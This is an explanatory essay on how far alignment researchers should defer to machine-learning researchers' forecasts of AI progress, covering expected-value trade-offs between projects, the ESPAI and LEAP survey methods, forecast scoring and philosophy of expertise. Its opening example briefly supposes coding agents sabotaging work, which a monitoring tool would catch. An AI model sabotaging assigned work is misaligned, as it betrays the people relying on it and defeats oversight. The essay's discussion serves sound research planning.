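# When should alignment researchers defer to mainstream machine-learning opinion on how AI capabilities will develop?

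## What does it mean to defer on AI capabilities, and why does it matter?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than today's. Alignment researchers need some forecast of how AI capabilities will develop, because a technique that suits present-day coding assistants may be useless with systems that run a company's research. Some of the best-known forecasters concerned with AI risk think AI could do most expert work within a few years, while machine-learning (ML) researchers at large have mostly given dates decades away in surveys. An alignment researcher can keep their own forecast, adopt the majority's, or move part of the way toward it.

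A researcher with funding for one project at the end of 2026 might have to choose between two. She could build a tool that monitors coding agents for signs of sabotage, which would take two years, or develop a theory of how learning systems come to have goals and train students in it, which would take fifteen. Her own model of AI progress gives even odds of advanced AI within five years. The published researchers who answered the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND.

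Some invented but plausible numbers show how the choice of forecast can change her decision. Suppose a project is worth nothing if advanced AI arrives before it is finished, and the theory, if finished in time, is worth three times as much as the tool. Her model gives a 20% chance of arrival within two years and 80% within fifteen. The tool then has an expected value of 0.8 and the theory 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so she should build the tool. A mainstream forecast with a median two decades away might give 10% and 40%. The tool is then worth 0.9 and the theory 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, twice as much. If she averages the two forecasts, the theory has the higher expected value when the mainstream one gets more than about 18% of the weight.

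Real projects are more complicated. A theory that arrives late may still be useful, and if advanced AI is close, an additional researcher may contribute more now than in a crowded field ten years from now. These considerations would change the threshold, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give the survey.

### Deference and its degrees

To defer is to adopt someone else's judgement, wholly or partly, because it is theirs and not because you have checked the reasons. If the researcher changes her mind after working through a survey respondent's argument that training data will run short, she has learned something but has not deferred. She also isn't deferring in this sense if she builds the tool because her team leader asked her to, since she can follow that instruction without changing what she believes.

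Some deference is unavoidable because there are too many important questions for anyone to study them all. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, a 2025 essay on the web forum LessWrong, starts from this observation and also lists ways that deferring can go wrong. For example, many people can make the same error because they all trusted the same source, or a question can seem settled when it isn't.

Deference comes in degrees. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of advanced AI within fifteen years at 80%, while the mainstream forecast is 40%. She can adopt the mainstream forecast outright. She can average it with her own, giving it a weight of, say, a quarter, which yields 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70%. Or she can start from the mainstream forecast and adjust it for what she knows that the forecasters did not. Suppose she has seen unpublished test results that she thinks are three times as likely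 if advanced AI comes within fifteen years as if it does not. A probability of 40% is odds of 2 to 3, and multiplying by three gives 6 to 3, or 67%.

The last two methods give similar results here, but averaging only requires her to judge how far to trust each forecast, and the result always lies between the two. If she starts from the mainstream figure instead, she has to name the evidence that moves her away from it and leave out anything the respondents had already taken into account. If her evidence were a scaling result that every conference author has read, multiplying by three would count it twice.

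To do any of this, a researcher needs to know what she thinks on her own. *Independent impression*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's topic guide, defines the term as a belief formed by a process that excludes deference to others. Such a belief can draw on other people's arguments, but not on the mere fact that they hold a view. Its counterpart, the all-things-considered view, does take that fact into account. The idea goes back to a comment on the blog *Overcoming Bias* by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for what each person thinks before factoring in everyone else. According to the same entry, Gregory Lewis later drew the same distinction using credence, or degree of belief, contrasting "credence by my lights" with "credence all things considered".

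In the example, 80% is the researcher's independent impression and 70% is her all-things-considered view. If she tells a colleague "70%" without saying which it is, and the colleague, being modest, averages that figure with the survey's, the survey counts twice. If a third person then averages in the colleague's number, the survey counts again, and a group can come close to agreement with very little independent thought. The main reason to report the two figures separately is to prevent this effect, called an information cascade.

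A researcher's all-things-considered view is the natural guide for choosing a project, because it uses everything she knows, including that other informed people disagree with her. However, if every alignment researcher acted on the same pooled forecast, they might all choose the same sort of project, and a field facing this much uncertainty probably benefits from having some people work on each timescale. That is a reason to divide labour, and a researcher can accept it without becoming more confident in her own forecast.

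### Whose views compete

In practice, "mainstream ML opinion" means the spread of answers from researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences, because those are the people surveyors have asked. ESPAI is the largest source. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round and lists earlier ones with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Staff at the leading AI companies are another group, with the advantage of seeing models before the public does. The safety community consists of researchers and forecasters whose main concern is harm from advanced AI. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate probability forecasts in tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, and few of them are AI specialists.

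These groups overlap a good deal. ESPAI selects people by where they publish, regardless of employer or opinion, so a scientist at Google DeepMind who writes conference papers on alignment could belong to the mainstream, the company staff and the safety community at once.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, which gives some idea of where opinion divides. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies and nine were academics. The interviewers found eight participants through workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the main ML conferences, and another ten through referrals and contacts, some of them made in a training programme for alignment researchers. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks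 from AI, a view many people would attribute to the safety community. The researchers disagreed about whether automation would set off explosive growth in capabilities, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers.

The sample cannot show how common any of these opinions is, because most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part, and they looked for authors by searching for terms such as "intelligence explosion". Even so, it shows that a researcher who decides to "defer to ML researchers" still has to say which ones. In their review of the forecasting literature, Sarma and colleagues report that even people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

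### Four things to forecast

The term "AI forecasting" covers at least four kinds of question, and a conference author's opinion may deserve a lot of weight on one kind and hardly any on another.

The narrowest question concerns next year's benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for marking the answers, so we can check a forecast of the scores within months, with little room for dispute. People who train models have directly relevant knowledge, such as which methods have worked in small trial runs.

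A broader question is whether scaling will continue. As developers increase a model's size, data and computing power, its prediction error has tended to fall along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. Anyone forecasting from a scaling law has to judge whether the curve will hold, whether investors will fund further scaling, and whether lower error will keep producing useful abilities. Training in ML helps with the first and last of these questions, but an economist or someone who follows the chip industry may be a better guide to investment. Sarma and colleagues count computing trends, capital investment and scaling laws among the inputs that carry real predictive signal.

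The question that gets the most attention is when human-level AI will arrive, and the answer depends heavily on the definition. ESPAI asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in the safety community, has built its model around an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. A company could reach that point years before machines could do every task. If the researcher in the opening case has something like an Automated Coder in mind when she says "advanced AI", some of her apparent disagreement with the survey arises because she and the respondents are dating different events. But according to Sarma and colleagues, even people who share both the definition and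 the information still disagree substantially.

Effects on the economy are a further step away, because they depend on how fast firms reorganise, what the law allows and what customers will accept, none of which an ML education teaches. The survey respondents seem to recognise this. In 2023 their even-odds date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after their date for HLMI.

Forecasters do not always separate the four. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, describes a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Someone could be confident about the software but doubtful about the cures, which must go through laboratory work and clinical trials. A single probability for the whole scenario would not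 show that difference.

The choice between the tool and the theory depends on when AI systems will make the project pointless. The question about human-level AI is the closest match, though neither HLMI nor the Automated Coder fits exactly. She may well defer to ML researchers about next year's benchmarks, but that would help her little with this choice.

### Inside views, outside views and scores

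An inside view is a forecast built from a model of the particular case and its causes. For example, AI Futures Project based its original model on measurements by the evaluation group METR of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. It used these to estimate how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need. A critic can dispute each assumption in such a model separately.

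The weakness is that changing one assumption can shift the forecast by years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. An update in 2026 moved the dates slightly earlier again. The November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Forecasters should revise in light of new evidence, but revisions this frequent make it hard to plan a fifteen-year project around any one version.

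A researcher taking an outside view sets the causal story aside and looks at how similar cases turned out, or how accurate such forecasters have been. The researcher might check how often the developers of a new technology correctly predicted its arrival, or compare ML researchers' past predictions about benchmarks with the results. These past cases are called the reference class, and it is hard to say which cases belong in it when an event has no close precedent.

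Deference usually rests on an outside view, because a researcher who has not checked a forecaster's arguments has to judge the forecaster by their record or position. But an inside view is not the same as an independent impression. A researcher can work out an outside view herself, and it will be part of her independent impression. She can also defer to someone else's inside view, for example by taking a date from the AI Futures Project without examining the model behind it. This happens easily in a small field where people read the same forecasts, so a researcher who thinks she is weighing her own judgement against the mainstream may really be choosing between two groups to defer to.

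Judging forecasters by their track records requires a way to score their forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual score for a single forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

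Suppose the researcher and a panel of ML authors each forecast whether AI systems will pass four benchmarks by the end of next year. She gives each benchmark a 90% chance of being passed, the panel gives each 60%, and the systems pass three.

| | Three passes | One failure | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher (90%) | 3 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.03 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | 0.84 / 4 = 0.21 |
| Panel (60%) | 3 × (0.6 − 1)² = 0.48 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | 0.84 / 4 = 0.21 |

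They tie, because she was too confident by 15 percentage points, the panel was too cautious by the same amount, and the score penalises both errors equally. Someone who had said 75% throughout would have scored 0.1875. In general, if an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*, so nobody can expect to gain by stating a probability other than the one they believe.

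Four questions are far too few to rank forecasters. If the systems had passed all four, the researcher would have scored 0.01 and the panel 0.16, and one extra pass would have made her look like much the better forecaster. A useful record needs many questions with known outcomes, preferably ones that do not all depend on the same trend. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main gaps in the study of human-level AI. Most of the available evidence on who forecasts AI well comes from benchmark questions, because they resolve every year. A researcher who relies on this evidence is assuming that skill at predicting next year's scores carries over to predicting a date decades away.

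## What do ML researchers expect, and how firm are their answers?

ESPAI's 2023 respondents put HLMI at 2047 but the full automation of labour at 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Before giving either date any weight, a researcher should know how AI Impacts, which runs the survey, combined thousands of answers into a single year.

### How ESPAI produces a date

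For the 2023 round of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, puts the response rate at 15% in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. AI Impacts paid people to take part, and its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

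In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked respondents when HLMI would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They randomly assigned each respondent one of two forms of the question. Respondents given the fixed-probability form estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Those given the fixed-year form estimated the chance that HLMI would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years.

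Either form yields three points on a curve of probability against time. To estimate the rest of the curve, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's points. Its density at time *t* is proportional to *t*^(*k* − 1) · e^(−*t*/*θ*), where *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it along the time axis. The distribution starts at zero today and has a long tail, which suits someone who thinks HLMI could come soon but might take a century. Two parameters usually can't match three points exactly, so the curve usually only passes near them.

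The last step is to average the curves. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability that HLMI arrives by time *t*, the aggregate is (*F*₁(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*. In the 2023 survey, *n* was 1,714, and the aggregate curve reached 50% in 2047.

An average of this kind hides how much people disagree. Suppose three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%. The aggregate is 50%, the same as if all three were unsure and had said 50%. But two of these respondents hold strong and opposite opinions, and an alignment researcher would do well to find out why before relying on the average.

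*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 answers and recommends showing the range of individual responses. Fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both require judgement calls. For example, one can take the median probability for each year instead of the mean. If five people say 90%, 85%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the mean is 47% and the median is 30%. Neither is wrong, but someone who reads "researchers give even odds" will probably not realise that most of the group could think the event unlikely.

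### How the date has moved

The aggregate date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. (AI Impacts first reported 2059 for 2022 and revised it after cleaning the data.) Over the next year, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027.

Inviting authors from more venues is unlikely to have caused the change, since Grace and colleagues found that the expansion made no notable difference to opinion. But expectations for specific tasks barely changed. Across the 32 tasks that both rounds asked about, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the even-odds date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. HLMI depends on whichever tasks turn out to be hardest, so its date need not follow the average task. Still, it is hard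 to say what respondents had learned about particular abilities that would move the HLMI date 13 years earlier.

AI Impacts summed up the 2024 round as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expectations moved earlier again. Sarma and colleagues describe a consistent shift toward earlier estimates across surveys. That is true from 2016 onward, but the oldest survey they list, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, found roughly even odds by mid-century. That date was earlier than the one from ESPAI's first round, though the two surveys questioned different groups.

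### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The difference between the two question forms is larger than most of the changes between rounds. In 2023, respondents who received the fixed-probability form gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, by about 2040. Those who received the fixed-year form gave 34 years, or about 2057. Anchoring is one plausible explanation, since being asked for a probability 50 years from now may make half a century seem like a normal amount of time for HLMI to take.

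Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight them equally, and the 2047 date combines two quite different answers. The evidence that researchers' expectations have moved earlier since 2022 is stronger than the evidence for any particular date, because even the 34 years from the slower form is less than the 37 years that both forms together gave in 2022.

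The difference between the dates for HLMI and full automation of labour is larger still. AI Impacts counts labour as fully automated when, for every occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave even odds of this by 2116, down from 2164 in the 2022 survey. The questions about tasks and occupations both told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, so the gap between 2047 and 2116 doesn't represent the time firms would need to adopt the technology.

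If HLMI means that machines can do every task, and an occupation consists of tasks, then full automation should be feasible as soon as HLMI is. Yet in all three rounds up to 2023, the dates for the two differed by more than sixty years. AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but random groups from the same population should give similar answers to nearly equivalent questions.

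Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ, but they point to several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have considered adoption despite being told not to, or may have associated "occupation" but not "task" with physical work.

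The 2047 date is the better guide to researchers' opinion if they simply misread the occupation question, but 2116 is better if thinking through concrete jobs made them more careful. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), the organisers acknowledged that leaving out the later answers biased their headline date.

Adamczewski recommends combining the two questions, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of the result. The HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047. The curve for full automation reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, so in 2047 it is between 10% and 50%. An equal mixture of the curves is therefore between 30% and 50% in 2047, probably near the bottom of that range, and reaches 50% some time after that.

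ML researchers' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, which suggests that their opinion isn't settled. Astronomers would predict the same date for the next solar eclipse whether they were asked for the year or for the chance of an eclipse by a given year. Among ML researchers, even the claim that human-level AI will more likely than not arrive this century holds for one wording but not the other.

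Many respondents seem aware that opinion is divided. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, and 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". Forecasts also varied by region, with respondents who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expecting HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

For the researcher choosing between the two-year tool and the fifteen-year theory, the fixed-probability answers would give a mainstream forecast of roughly 10% within two years and 50% within fifteen. The answers about full automation would give roughly 5% and 12%. With her own forecast and the payoffs as before, the theory becomes the better choice once she gives the mainstream forecast more than about 25% of the weight using the first set of answers, or more than about 11% using the second. If she defers completely,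 both wordings favour the theory. If she gives the mainstream only a modest weight, her decision could depend on which question she looked up.

### Who answers, and who does not

A low response rate can distort a survey if the people who ignore it think differently from those who answer. One reader of Grace's post presenting the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey.

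Grace replies in the FAQ that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but around 10% is typical when the list has more than 20,000 names. A comparable 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. ESPAI's response rate is therefore no worse than those of similar surveys, but the 85% who didn't respond might still have answered differently.

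Grace's other replies address that concern more directly. The invitation did not mention risk, so most people could not have decided whether to take part on that basis. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and people answered an average of 96% of the questions they saw. (Some questions have few answers because AI Impacts randomly showed them to only a fraction of respondents.) Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which is a rough upper limit on the share who were safety researchers.

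Grace also found that respondents who had given these impacts little or no thought gave the same median chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence that safety researchers did not produce the survey's best-known finding on risk. It is weaker evidence about the survey's dates, because people can agree about how dangerous a technology is and disagree about when it will arrive.

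The one measured bias that clearly bears on dates points the other way. People who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI sooner. The effect is probably small. If they made up a third of respondents, they would be about 40% of the people invited, and correcting for an 11-year difference in forecasts would move the overall date earlier by less than one year. Changing the form of the question moves it much further.

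Some answers may also rest on misunderstandings. When Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much of some input, such as funding or training data, surprisingly many people answered 0% or 100%. Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and calls them rough estimates. She argues for collecting them because every AI policy already relies on a guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

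### What a repeated panel adds

ESPAI draws a new sample each time, so its results could change between rounds partly because different people answer. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. Its experts include economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, so it does not directly measure opinion among ML researchers.

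The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. To qualify, the system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

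The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it is not an even-odds date. If we treat the median answers as one person's forecast, the chance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065. Even odds therefore fall in the late 2050s, which is later than ESPAI's 2047 even though LEAP's milestone is easier to reach, since it excludes physical work and allows a higher cost. Differences in who answered could explain the gap, as could differences in wording, given how much wording affects the answers in ESPAI.

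Asking whether panelists will agree is a way to settle a forecast when no one can measure the outcome directly. It works reasonably well for AGI, because a majority of the panel would presumably come to agree after the system appeared, though perhaps with a delay. The same method caused confusion in an earlier wave, in which panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and forecast what share of the panel would say that each one best matched reality. The announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reported the 23% share forecast for rapid progress as a 23% chance that it would happen.

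An expected share of 23% is different from a 23% chance, because people with different views of how the panel will vote can expect the same share. One person might be certain that exactly 23% of the panel will pick the rapid scenario, which leaves no chance of a majority picking it. Another might think there is a 46% chance that half the panel will pick it and a 54% chance that nobody will. The reported figure is compatible with both views and with anything between them.

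In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) criticised how the institute had framed the scenario question, and a commenter on the announcement argued that the institute had misreported the answers. The institute corrected its report in November 2025. According to the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI in 2030 most closely matches the rapid scenario. Anyone who took the earlier figure to be the experts' probability of rapid progress was therefore deferring to a forecast the experts had not made.

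*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the report on LEAP's first results, finds that about half the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So a researcher who defers to the median expert is siding with some well-informed people against others.

### How far opinion moved in 2026

The clearest evidence of recent change comes from a question LEAP asked in the summer of 2025 and repeated in the spring of 2026. Panelists predicted how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

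Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. But 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. This is a real but modest shift toward larger expected effects, which could happen without any change in the date people expect for AGI.

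People inside AI companies made more dramatic public statements. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that these companies are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every metric of intelligence. In September, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported a warning from prominent AI scientists that the world is not ready for a rapid intelligence explosion.

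Some experts also admitted they were wrong. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts now say superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027. Such admissions show that informed people can change their minds a great deal, but they are a poor guide to how many have, because a researcher who announces a reversal makes news, while one who still expects AGI in 2050 usually does not. Petitions have a similar problem, since they leave out people who read them and disagreed. Opinion inside the companies also can't stand for the views of conference authors as a whole, given the divide that Field and colleagues found between company researchers and academics.

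A survey of AI researchers in autumn 2026 found widespread concern, with more than half favouring slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Someone might want to slow development because they expect superintelligence within two years, or serious misuse of much weaker systems over the next twenty, so this result shouldn't be read as a forecast.

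A remark by Stephanie Chan, another signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, is more useful to someone deciding whether to defer. Chan has worked in AI for a decade and says the speed of progress surprises her every few months, no matter how often she updates her predictions. Forecasters who use their evidence well should sometimes be surprised by fast progress and sometimes by slow progress. If they can predict that their next revision will move a forecast date closer, they should move it closer now.

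One person's experience cannot show that the whole field makes this error, and ESPAI's date barely changed for six years before it moved sharply. But the 2047 figure is three years old, and a researcher who relies on it at the end of 2026 has to decide how much to adjust it for later developments. The LEAP experts had seen most of those developments by May 2026, and their median year was still 2050.

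## When does expertise give a reason to defer?

Suppose the researcher adjusts the 2047 date for its age and still finds it much later than her own. Before moving toward it, she needs some reason to think that the people who gave it know more about the question than she does. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a general version of her problem, which many philosophers have since taken up. A novice, such as a juror listening to rival engineers, hears two apparent experts contradict each other and can't judge the subject directly. Goldman asks whether the novice can have good reasons to trust one of them more without becoming an expert.

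Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and has the skill to answer new questions about it correctly. Knowing a little more than the average person is not enough, since the average person may know almost nothing. Someone who can recite every position on a question is an expert only in a weaker sense, because they may still have the answer wrong.

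Many ML researchers are experts in the strong sense on training neural networks. It is much less clear that anyone is such an expert on when human-level AI will arrive. People who know the literature on timelines well give dates decades apart, so many of them must be badly wrong.

### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice might use as evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

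A novice usually can't check the premises of a technical argument, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts answering more objections as a weak sign of greater knowledge, but warns against relying on quick, smooth answers, which people can rehearse. An alignment researcher is better placed than a juror because she can often follow an argument about training data or chip supply, though if the argument itself convinces her, she is no longer deferring.

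Agreement among experts is only worth something if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and one expert is three times as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. Learning that this expert believes it raises its probability to 75%. A second expert, Y, then agrees with the first, X. Y's agreement multiplies the odds by

P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is true) / P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is false).

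If Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, the ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1 and the probability that X is right stays at 75%. If Y checks X's reasoning and would agree 80% of the time when X is right but only 40% when X is wrong, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises to 86%. A thousand experts who go along with X as in the first case add no evidence beyond X's opinion. So the number of people who answered a survey is a poor measure of how much evidence it contains, unless we know how they formed their opinions.

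Third-party appraisals include credentials, which Goldman treats as another form of agreement. Established members of a field certify people who have mastered its methods and accept its basic facts. A NeurIPS paper is good evidence that a researcher can produce new results in machine learning, but its reviewers did not assess whether the researcher can predict where the field will be in twenty years. AI Impacts therefore selected its respondents by a credential for research rather than forecasting.

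Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, people have interests in different forecasts. Companies attract investment when people expect fast progress, and safety organisations may raise money more easily when people think advanced AI is near. An academic whose methods have been displaced by large models might prefer to think that scaling will stall. Alignment researchers also belong to a field with shared biases. Goldman worries most about biases of this kind, because agreement among colleagues then provides no protection.

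Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Novices can use them, even if they can't judge an expert's answer when it is given, because some answers become easy to check later. Almost nobody in 2000 could have worked out whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. If someone repeatedly gets such questions right, especially questions with many possible answers, luck is an unlikely explanation.

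Forecasts suit this test well because anyone can check them once the date has passed. Whether skill at predicting next year's benchmark results carries over to predicting when human-level AI will arrive depends partly on how people acquire that skill.

### What building AI teaches

In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, published a joint account of when to trust it. They concluded that the environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict the outcome, and that the person needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters meet both conditions when they sense that a building is about to collapse. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, and their confidence is no guide to their accuracy.

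Kahneman and Klein also pointed out that professionals often have real expertise in one part of their job and very little in another. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable but poor at spotting signs of fraud. These professionals may not notice when they have moved from a part they know well to one they don't.

An engineer who trains models gets feedback within hours or weeks, in an environment where error tends to fall along smooth curves. If she has a hunch that a training run is about to fail, her colleagues should take it seriously. People who forecast benchmark scores a year ahead get less practice, perhaps a few dozen rounds in a career, and only if they write their predictions down. Nobody has had direct feedback on forecasts of when machines will do every task.

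So building AI systems probably makes people better at forecasting the results of their next experiments, and somewhat better at forecasting next year's models, but it gives little reason to trust their intuitions about dates decades away. These conditions apply to intuition, not to explicit models of progress. If an ML researcher publishes the assumptions behind such a model, others can assess it without trusting the researcher's intuition.

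The forum essay *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* discusses how far to trust Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work helped make neural networks successful. It is mainly about AI risk, on which Hinton and Bengio disagree with LeCun, but much of the reasoning also applies to capabilities. One reason to trust them is that they committed to neural networks when most of the field preferred programs that manipulate explicit symbols, and kept working on them from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s despite having little progress to show.

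According to the essay, however, the pioneers of neural networks were drawn to them because brains are made of neurons, whereas the networks probably succeeded more because of their rich, high-dimensional representations. One reader objected that this was not obviously a bad reason, since the pioneers copied the brain because it is so capable and ended up with capable systems. The essay also notes that the pioneers, like nearly everyone else, did not foresee how quickly AI would advance in the years just before its publication. It concludes that AI forecasting has no experts comparable to the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb could do.

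Hinton, LeCun and Bengio's bet on neural networks is good evidence of their judgement, but it is a small sample. When many researchers back different approaches, someone will have chosen the one that succeeds, perhaps by luck. LeCun had also worked in Hinton's group, and Bengio had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, so by Goldman's test their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three researchers who hadn't influenced each other.

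The safety community meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions no better than ML researchers do. Someone who has thought about timelines for twenty years has had just as little feedback on the date of human-level AI as an ML conference author. The lack of feedback lowers the weight an alignment researcher should give to ML credentials, but it gives her no reason to trust her own intuition more.

### Complete deference and where it fails

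Even a real expert may deserve less than complete deference. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines complete deference using conditional probability. To treat someone as an expert about *A* is to hold, for any probability *x* the expert may have, that

P(*A* | the expert's probability for *A* is *x*) = *x*.

If I treat the weather forecaster as an expert and her probability of rain is 60%, mine is too. The definition also constrains what I believe before I hear the forecast. Suppose the researcher hasn't seen the survey yet and thinks it equally likely to give a 30% or a 50% chance of advanced AI within fifteen years. If she treats the survey as an expert, her own probability must already be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 40%. If her probability is 80% while she expects the survey to give 30% or 50%, she isn't deferring to it completely.

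Complete deference is unwarranted when an alignment researcher has reason to doubt the expert's judgement. Elga's example is a forecaster who has plenty of data but is obviously drunk. A measured bias is easier to correct for. Suppose a panel of ML authors gives a benchmark a 40% chance of being passed by the end of next year. If the researcher knows that 60% of the events to which the panel gave 40% in the past happened, her probability should be about 60%. She still relies on the panel's forecast, but adjusts it for the known bias.

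It also fails when she knows something the expert does not. Elga imagines secretly seeding the clouds while the forecaster, unaware of this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. The sensible probability is the one the forecaster would give if told about the seeding. If P′ stands for the expert's probabilities and *X* for the extra information, the rule becomes

P(*A* | the expert's probabilities are P′) = P′(*A* | *X*).

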